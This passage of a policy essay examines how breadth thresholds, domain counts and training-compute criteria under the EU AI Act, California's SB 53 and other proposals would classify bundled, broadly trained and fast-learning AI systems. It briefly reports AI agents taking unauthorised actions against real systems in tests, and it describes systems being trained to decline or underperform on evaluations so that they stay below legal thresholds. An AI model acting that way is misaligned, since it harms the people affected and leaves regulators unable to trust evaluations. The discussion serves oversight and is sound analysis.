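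ADeLe's scoring deals with a weakness of plain benchmark averages, which go up if someone adds easy questions. The scores also help predict how a model will do on new questions. Given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, a predictor built on ADeLe identifies the one it gets right at least 85% of the time.

Burden and colleagues want the levels to reflect how many people can reach them, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 4 question. Testing a level that one person in 100,000 can reach would take roughly 100,000 people, so they suggest measuring the lower levels and extrapolating. Their illustration uses the scales without this adjustment and describes 3.0 as "intermediate", which doesn't fit a level that only one person in 1,000 can reach. So a threshold of 4.0 doesn't yet correspond to any particular human standard.

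### Which models pass at 4.0

A regulator still has to turn four scores into one decision. Burden and colleagues compare three averages. The arithmetic mean lets a high score make up for a low one, the geometric mean does so less, and the harmonic mean (4 divided by the sum of 1 ÷ each score) punishes a low score most. They tried them on 15 models, of which the newest date from 2024 and early 2025. These are nine of the 15:

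| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Passes at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | No |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | No |
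| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | No |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | No |

Burden and colleagues write that a threshold of 4.0 seems to capture the models that users and experts would intuitively call general-purpose, and name GPT-4o as an example. Their own table contradicts this, because GPT-4o scores below 4.0 on all three averages. GPT-4o would pass at 3.75, the next lower threshold they tried, but LLaMA-3.1-405B would miss by 0.02. At 3.5, every model in the table except GPT-3.5 Turbo would pass.

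At 4.0, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, meaning that it learned to imitate the larger model's output, counts as general-purpose, while a LLaMA model with 405 billion parameters does not. Perhaps the small model really is more general, because it learned a way of reasoning that helps with many kinds of question. But the result may also come from the choice of domains. None of the four tests how much a model knows, where a larger network ought to have an advantage. GPT-4o also gets no extra credit for handling speech and images, because Burden and colleagues count only a model's best type of input and output.

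The models in the table are too old to be much use to a regulator assessing current products. Since o1 scored 5.33 in this test, leading models from 2026 would presumably all pass the 4.0 threshold, which would matter mostly for small or specialised ones. Burden and colleagues designed the method to last about two years and expect regulators to keep revising the threshold.

### Passing without the ability to learn

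A regulator could set a pass mark in each domain and count the passes instead of averaging. Burden and colleagues offer three passes out of four as one possible rule. Learning is one of the four domains, so a model could fail it and still count as general-purpose.

Their per-domain results appear only as plots, so two models with invented scores will have to show how this works:

| | Model P | Model Q |
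|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 5 | 3.5 |
| Comprehension and expression | 5 | 3.5 |
| Reasoning | 5 | 6 |
| Learning and abstraction | 1 | 6 |
| Domains passed at 4.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.00 | 4.75 |
| Geometric mean | 3.34 | 4.58 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.50 | 4.42 |

Under the three-out-of-four rule, P is general-purpose and Q isn't, although P can barely learn and Q learns extremely well. P also passes under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric and harmonic means, P fails and Q passes.

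Burden and colleagues think the arithmetic mean may be good enough, because the choice of average made little difference to the 15 models. The largest gap between a model's arithmetic and harmonic means was 0.14. But all 15 were single language models with fairly even scores. A bundle's scores need not be even, because each depends on a different specialist, so the choice of average matters most for bundles, which weren't in the sample.

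They defend the lenient rule by saying that even the best models have blind spots, perhaps because of gaps in their training data. That is a reasonable excuse for a model that is weak at attention or reasoning, particularly if it could learn to do better, but a poor one for a model that is weak at learning, since a system would make up for those gaps by learning.

A stricter rule would reject P. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes levels that a system reaches only if it meets a threshold in every family of abilities, and it gives learning as an example of a family. It scores each family by the system's worst result on that family's tests. Burden and colleagues also considered requiring a pass in every domain, but found that the number of qualifying models shrinks rapidly as the threshold rises. A compromise would be to require a pass in learning and in any one of the other three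 domains, which would admit Q but not P.

This would help only if the learning score measured learning, which is doubtful in ADeLe. The score comes from answers to existing benchmark questions that a language model rated as demanding a lot of abstraction. No one teaches the model something new and then tests it again. If B's training data covered enough similar questions, B could get a high learning score without learning anything during the test. Burden and colleagues tell examiners to check for leaked questions and to keep refreshing the test, but B could still score high if it had trained on questions of the same kind.

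A's result would depend on what the examiner tests. Burden and colleagues first exclude anything that can't take instructions for varied tasks. This would remove A's chess program if it accepts only chess positions, but the chat window as a whole does take instructions. The AI Act's definition covers models, but Burden and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how much of the surrounding software to include in the test. Most of A's 20 models may fail if the examiner tests them one at a time, but A could have the same scores as P if the examiner tests the router and all 20 specialists together.

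## What breadth thresholds in law regulate

Burden and colleagues leave policymakers to decide whether to test a model or the whole product around it. EU lawmakers had already chosen to apply the AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI to models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

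### A definition without a number

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many other products. The definition is structured like a task count but gives no numbers. It uses "competently" instead of a pass mark and "a wide range" instead of a breadth threshold.

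"Significant generality" could require more than the ability to do many tasks, since otherwise lawmakers would have had no reason to mention the tasks separately. A court might take it to mean the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, which would include C and might exclude B. But the Act doesn't define the phrase, and its recitals, the introductory notes that help courts interpret a law, support a different reading.

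ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 98 Model determination based on parameters* reproduces the most specific of them. A model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and has trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means learning by predicting hidden parts of raw data, such as the next word in a text, without labels written by people.

Anyone who holds the broad-training doubt will find this odd, because lawmakers treated a large amount of data as a sign of generality. They also considered the amount of data but not its variety. In experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the number of different tasks determined whether a network memorised them or learned a general method, even when the amount of training was the same. A test based on parameters and data volume would have put both kinds of network in the same category.

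Recital 98 makes more sense as a prediction of skill. Large collections of text usually cover many subjects, and a big model trained on such a collection will usually be competent at many tasks, as the definition requires.

### Compute in place of a task list

In July 2025 the Commission told companies how to apply the definition. It decided that a precise list of tasks was not feasible and instead used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under its "indicative criterion", a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

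For many language models, training compute is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ floating-point operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality, but favors it because it combines model size and data in one number that companies can estimate easily.

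Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, gives the draft's threshold as 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models in its sample were unrepresentative research projects. Even the final sample doesn't fit Recital 98 well. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the recital's number, but misses the compute threshold because it used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but meets the threshold because it used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

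The Commission also allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that misses the criterion can still qualify if it displays significant generality. The guidelines give examples of narrow models that used 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, including a speech transcriber, a music generator and a chess player. The Commission declined to write a task list, but someone still has to judge whether a model's range of tasks is narrow. Compute only determines which side has to argue for an exception.

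The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The 2025 version still seems to be current, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which lists Commission guidelines up to July 2026, includes no later one on this subject. The Commission says it may take benchmarks into account in future. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

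The Act also has a higher tier, for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Their developers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Under *Article 51*, a model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, or if the European Commission designates it using the criteria in Annex XIII. These criteria include the quality or size of the training data, according to *Recital 111*. The Commission adds in its published answers to companies' questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it belongs in the tier.

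High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model that leads in only one field, such as protein design, cannot meet it, because a model must first count as general-purpose.

### The bundle, the network and the learner under the Act

Suppose each of A's 20 specialists has 500 million parameters and was trained on ten trillion tokens. Training each one took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, so none meets the criterion, and each can do only a narrow set of tasks. Training all 20 took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but the guidelines have no rule for adding up the training compute of separate models in one product.

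The product doesn't count as a general-purpose AI system either. Article 3 defines such a system as one that serves a variety of purposes and "is based on a general-purpose AI model". System A serves 20 purposes but contains no general-purpose model, so a bundle of truly narrow models meets neither definition, however many domains it passes.

B is a general-purpose model because it used 6 × 10²³ FLOP in a single network and generates text, even though its developers prepared it for every domain. C qualifies too if it used more than 10²³ FLOP on its 12 domains. If it used less, its developers could argue that it is out of scope, and the Commission would have to reply that its quick learning is a form of "significant generality".

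A would probably come into scope in practice, because companies often build specialists by adapting one general model. A would then contain a general-purpose model, and whoever put that model on the market would have duties. If A's company adapted a model it bought, it would have a model provider's duties only if its changes were large enough. The Commission's indicative test is whether the changes used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

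This test exists because a change in a model's generality should bring new duties, but compute is a poor measure of such changes in a system that learns easily. If C took 4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a customer would become responsible for a modified version only by using more than 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to modify it. A customer who teaches C marine insurance with ten worked examples would use a tiny fraction of that, or none if the examples are in the prompt. The better a model is at learning, the less compute its customers need to extend it, and the less likely they are to take on any duties. C's original developer keeps its duties, but may never hear about the insurance work.

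Merging has the opposite effect. Suppose A's specialists are larger, at 6 × 10²³ FLOP each, and the company merges them into one network. To estimate compute for the systemic-risk tier, the Commission adds up the compute behind all the merged parts, which comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the merged network is general-purpose, the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, although merging may have added no skill.

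### What still applies to a bundle

The Act also has rules for AI systems, which apply to A whatever is inside it. The Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of harmful manipulation. A company that offers a chatbot must tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. If a system is *high-risk*, for example because it affects hiring, education or policing, the company must also manage risks, keep logs, control data quality and provide for human oversight.

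In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on which systems are high-risk. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, if a company presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, so the system is high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027.

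This is also a breadth test, but it depends on how the company describes the product. If A's company advertises it as an assistant for any kind of work, A is high-risk. If the company lists the 20 domains and rules out hiring and exam marking, the same software may not be. The test treats A, B and C alike, which suits a rule about use. The test wouldn't cover a company that honestly excludes hiring and then finds that its model is good at it.

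### ESM3, a model with many tasks in one field

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. It works with a protein's sequence of building blocks, its three-dimensional shape and its function, and can fill in whichever part is missing. ESM3 has a domain count of 1 when the regulator's list has a single entry for protein design.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU should regulate ESM3 as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. They worry that someone could misuse it to help develop a biological weapon, and judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards an attack easier. They accept that this judgment is subjective and untested, and cite Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

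Their legal argument begins with Recital 98, which treats having at least a billion parameters as one sign of generality. The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion, and it can generate new proteins, predict their shapes, find sequences that fit a given shape and label their functions. They say the Act leaves open whether several tasks within one field can be "a wide range of distinct tasks". But Recital 99 gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as its typical example. The Commission's criterion also requires language or visual output, and its list of narrow models includes one of "physical systems".

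Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 escapes meaningful regulation because of the language condition. They say it easily meets the compute condition, since even the smallest version used 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 771 billion tokens. But by the Commission's formula, the smallest version's 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens give only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, 165 times less. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, comes to about 4.5 × 10²³, so the published FLOP figure is probably for that version. If so, the smallest version would also miss the compute threshold unless training went through the data more than 15 times. Qureshi and colleagues worry most about the smallest version, because anyone can download it.

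This matters for their proposals that the Commission designate ESM3 under the existing Act and revise the guidelines, either by dropping the language condition or by adding a test for generality within a specialised field. Dropping the language condition might bring in only the larger versions, and the company already controls access to those. To test for generality within one field, the Commission would have to decide how finely to divide protein design. It could be counted as one task or five, and by the same reasoning a chess program could count as broad because it plays openings, middlegames and endgames.

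Their third remedy seems better targeted. Lawmakers could amend the Act to let the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk whether or not it is general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues call this robust but slow. No one would then need to argue that ESM3 is general when the real concern is that it may be dangerous.

### California's threshold and Aguirre's proposal

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, covers far fewer models than the EU's rules. The law defines a frontier model as a *foundation model* (a broad model that developers can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, citing an analysis by Gomez and colleagues. That threshold is 1,000 times the one the Commission uses for generality. By outside estimates, even the general-purpose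 models from the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere are below it. The law's duties concern catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents.

Aguirre would require registration for a system that is strong in two of three properties: generality, autonomy and expertise. Unlike EU and California lawmakers, he includes the ability to learn new tasks in his definition of strong generality.

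The table applies these rules to four systems, assuming they all perform at expert level and act only when a user asks. Training C took 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the ESM3 column is for the largest version.

| | A: bundle | B: broadly trained network | C: general learner | ESM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | No | No | No | No |
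| California frontier model | No | No | No | No |
| Registration under Aguirre's proposal | No | Only if it can learn new tasks | Yes | No |

A falls outside all of these rules. Aguirre might accept that, since he wants people to build composite systems that they can monitor. He would also leave ESM3 unrestricted, because it has only one of his three properties, expert performance. So anyone who agrees with Qureshi and colleagues about the danger would need a separate rule for biological tools.

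### Limiting the harm that one product can do

A legislator might want a breadth threshold because a product with many uses can cause many kinds of harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* supports this aim by tracing the difficulty of regulating a general-purpose system to the number of its uses. A domain count ignores architecture, which is an advantage for this purpose. Bad legal advice does the same damage whether it comes from A's law specialist or from B. If a rule exempted bundles, a company could avoid it by rebuilding its product as one.

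The EU does, however, have some reason to regulate models separately from systems. Schwab and colleagues point out that developers establish a model's abilities in training and that every system built on the model inherits them. Those systems also inherit the model's defects. If one flaw in B makes it fail to follow its safety instructions, the flaw could affect all 20 domains and every product that other companies have built on B. A flaw in A's law specialist may stay in legal work. A rule meant to limit failures with a common cause should therefore be based on the number of models.

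A count also gives harmless and dangerous domains equal weight. A product that passes tests in 20 domains such as cookery, chess and poetry has a higher count than ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues' criticism applies to any rule under which regulators consider a model's dangers only if the model is broad, because a narrow model can still help someone do serious harm.

### Catching systems that can enter new domains

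Aguirre worries about abilities that nobody planned. If the rule is meant to address that worry, it needs to identify C, and a domain count does that badly. A threshold of ten domains covers A, which can't learn anything, but exempts a system that passes five domains today and could learn 30 more next month.

A regulator would be right to ignore how many models a system contains, because System A with a builder that trains new specialists can also enter new domains. The fault in a domain count is that it ignores how the system passed in each domain. Gutierrez and colleagues tried to correct this by excluding bundles of fixed-purpose systems from their definition, but someone who applied that exclusion literally might also exclude the bundle with the builder.

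The Act's definition has the same weakness as a count because it depends on what a model can do, not on how it gained those abilities. The Commission can consider more than a model's abilities when it designates the model for the higher tier, but only if the model is already general-purpose.

### Catching systems that act on their own

Breadth might also serve as a proxy for autonomy. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. What an agent can do in such a case depends heavily on its tools, its permissions and how long it can work unsupervised, none of which a domain count measures. A program that trades shares unsupervised all day may have a count of 1, while a chatbot that only answers questions may have a count of 20.

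Breadth does make autonomy more worrying, because an agent on a long task will meet obstacles outside its speciality, and a narrow agent will get stuck where a broad one finds a way round. That is a reason to combine the two properties, as Aguirre does, but not to measure one as a substitute for the other. For this aim, it hardly matters whether the agent is a bundle of narrow systems, provided they can pass work to each other reliably.

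Some critics would regulate what people do with models instead of what the models are. According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht thinks that countries without leading AI companies can do little about how others build models and should govern how people deploy them. Most of the 20 jurisdictions in their study already lean this way. The jurisdictions' bans on conduct outnumber their bans on capabilities by nearly four to one, and three quarters of their binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI.

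Schwab and colleagues object that enforcement then has to wait for harm. Some decisions, such as what goes into the training data, also come before any use. Leicht's approach would cover A, B and C equally well once someone deployed them for a regulated purpose, but it would give no warning that C was about to become useful for a new one.

### Counting the parts together

A regulator that wants to cover bundles could add up the domains or compute of all the components that one company controls. System A's 20 specialists would then total 20 domains, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

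This is easy for an assessor to apply, because company records show who owns what. But it would also cover products that nobody considers general. For example, a phone maker may own separate programs for dictation, photo sorting, navigation, spam filtering and chess. Adding up their domains makes sense only if the programs work as one product, so the rule would have to require something like a shared interface or a router that can pass work between them.

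A company could then sell 20 separate apps and let another firm supply the router. It could also split the models among subsidiaries, though a rule about common control should catch that. If seven independent firms each owned two or three of A's specialists, none would have more than 9 × 10²² FLOP. A group of agents from many companies would not be covered at all, because it has no common owner.

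### Adding held-out tasks

Held-out domains address Aguirre's worry more directly, but a developer that wants a high score on a public benchmark may prefer a low one if crossing a legal threshold brings new duties. It could tell its system to decline unfamiliar work during the test, or train it to do such work badly. Users might later find a prompt that restores the ability, as they did with the game AI Dungeon.

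An assessor would therefore have to find out whether a system can't do something or merely doesn't. This requires access to the model without its product restrictions and people skilled at drawing out hidden abilities. The Commission has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, but it accepts that outside evaluators are still few and may use inconsistent methods.

New tests are also expensive. If testing in each of ten unrelated domains cost as much as GPT-6 Astra's $26,000 run on ARC-AGI-3, testing one system would cost about $260,000. Beyond that, the assessor would have to pay people to write the exams, and to write new ones once those leaked.

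### Measuring the cost of adaptation

The assessor could also record how much instruction a system needs to learn each new domain, which would distinguish C from a fixed bundle and from a slow learner. This test suits a regulator that wants to catch systems that can enter unforeseen domains, and it works whether the learning happens in the prompt, in the parameters or in a builder.

This remedy takes the most work. Suppose the assessor uses ten domains and gives each system up to 10,000 examples in each. If an expert needs five minutes to write and check an example, the 100,000 examples take more than 8,000 hours. Stopping at 100 examples per domain cuts this to about 83 hours. The shorter test would miss systems that need more examples to learn, but those worry a regulator less.

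Developers could make their systems look like slow learners. They might block customers from adjusting the model, limit the length of the prompt during the test, or leave the builder out of the version they submit. Leaving out the builder is hard to prevent, because a company can describe each new specialist as an ordinary update. A rule could require companies to report how quickly they add domains after release, which would cost the assessor much less than a laboratory test. But companies could choose which updates to report as new domains.

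### Using compute instead

Compute takes assessors the least work to measure because companies calculate it themselves. Companies can also estimate it before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. In the EU, a company whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP has to provide evidence if it thinks the model doesn't belong in the higher tier.

A developer can evade a compute threshold by distilling a small model from a larger one, because the Commission's guidelines let companies leave out the compute that trained the larger model. This could be a big gap, since a small distilled model scored higher on Burden and colleagues' test than a much larger model that wasn't distilled. The guidelines also allow an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate, so a company that estimated 9.5 × 10²² FLOP in good faith could stay below the threshold even if its model took 1.2 × 10²³.

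An assessor can also learn little from compute about whether a network memorises or learns a general method. Any fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as developers get more ability from less compute.

The Commission partly allows for this by treating compute as a first indication and the range of tasks as the final test. A regulator could use the same order with better tests, giving short lessons in a few held-out domains only to models above the compute threshold and to distilled models whose parents were above it. That would limit the cost of testing, but it would still miss A, whose parts are all below the threshold, and it would miss the smallest version of ESM3 unless lawmakers wrote a separate rule for biological models.
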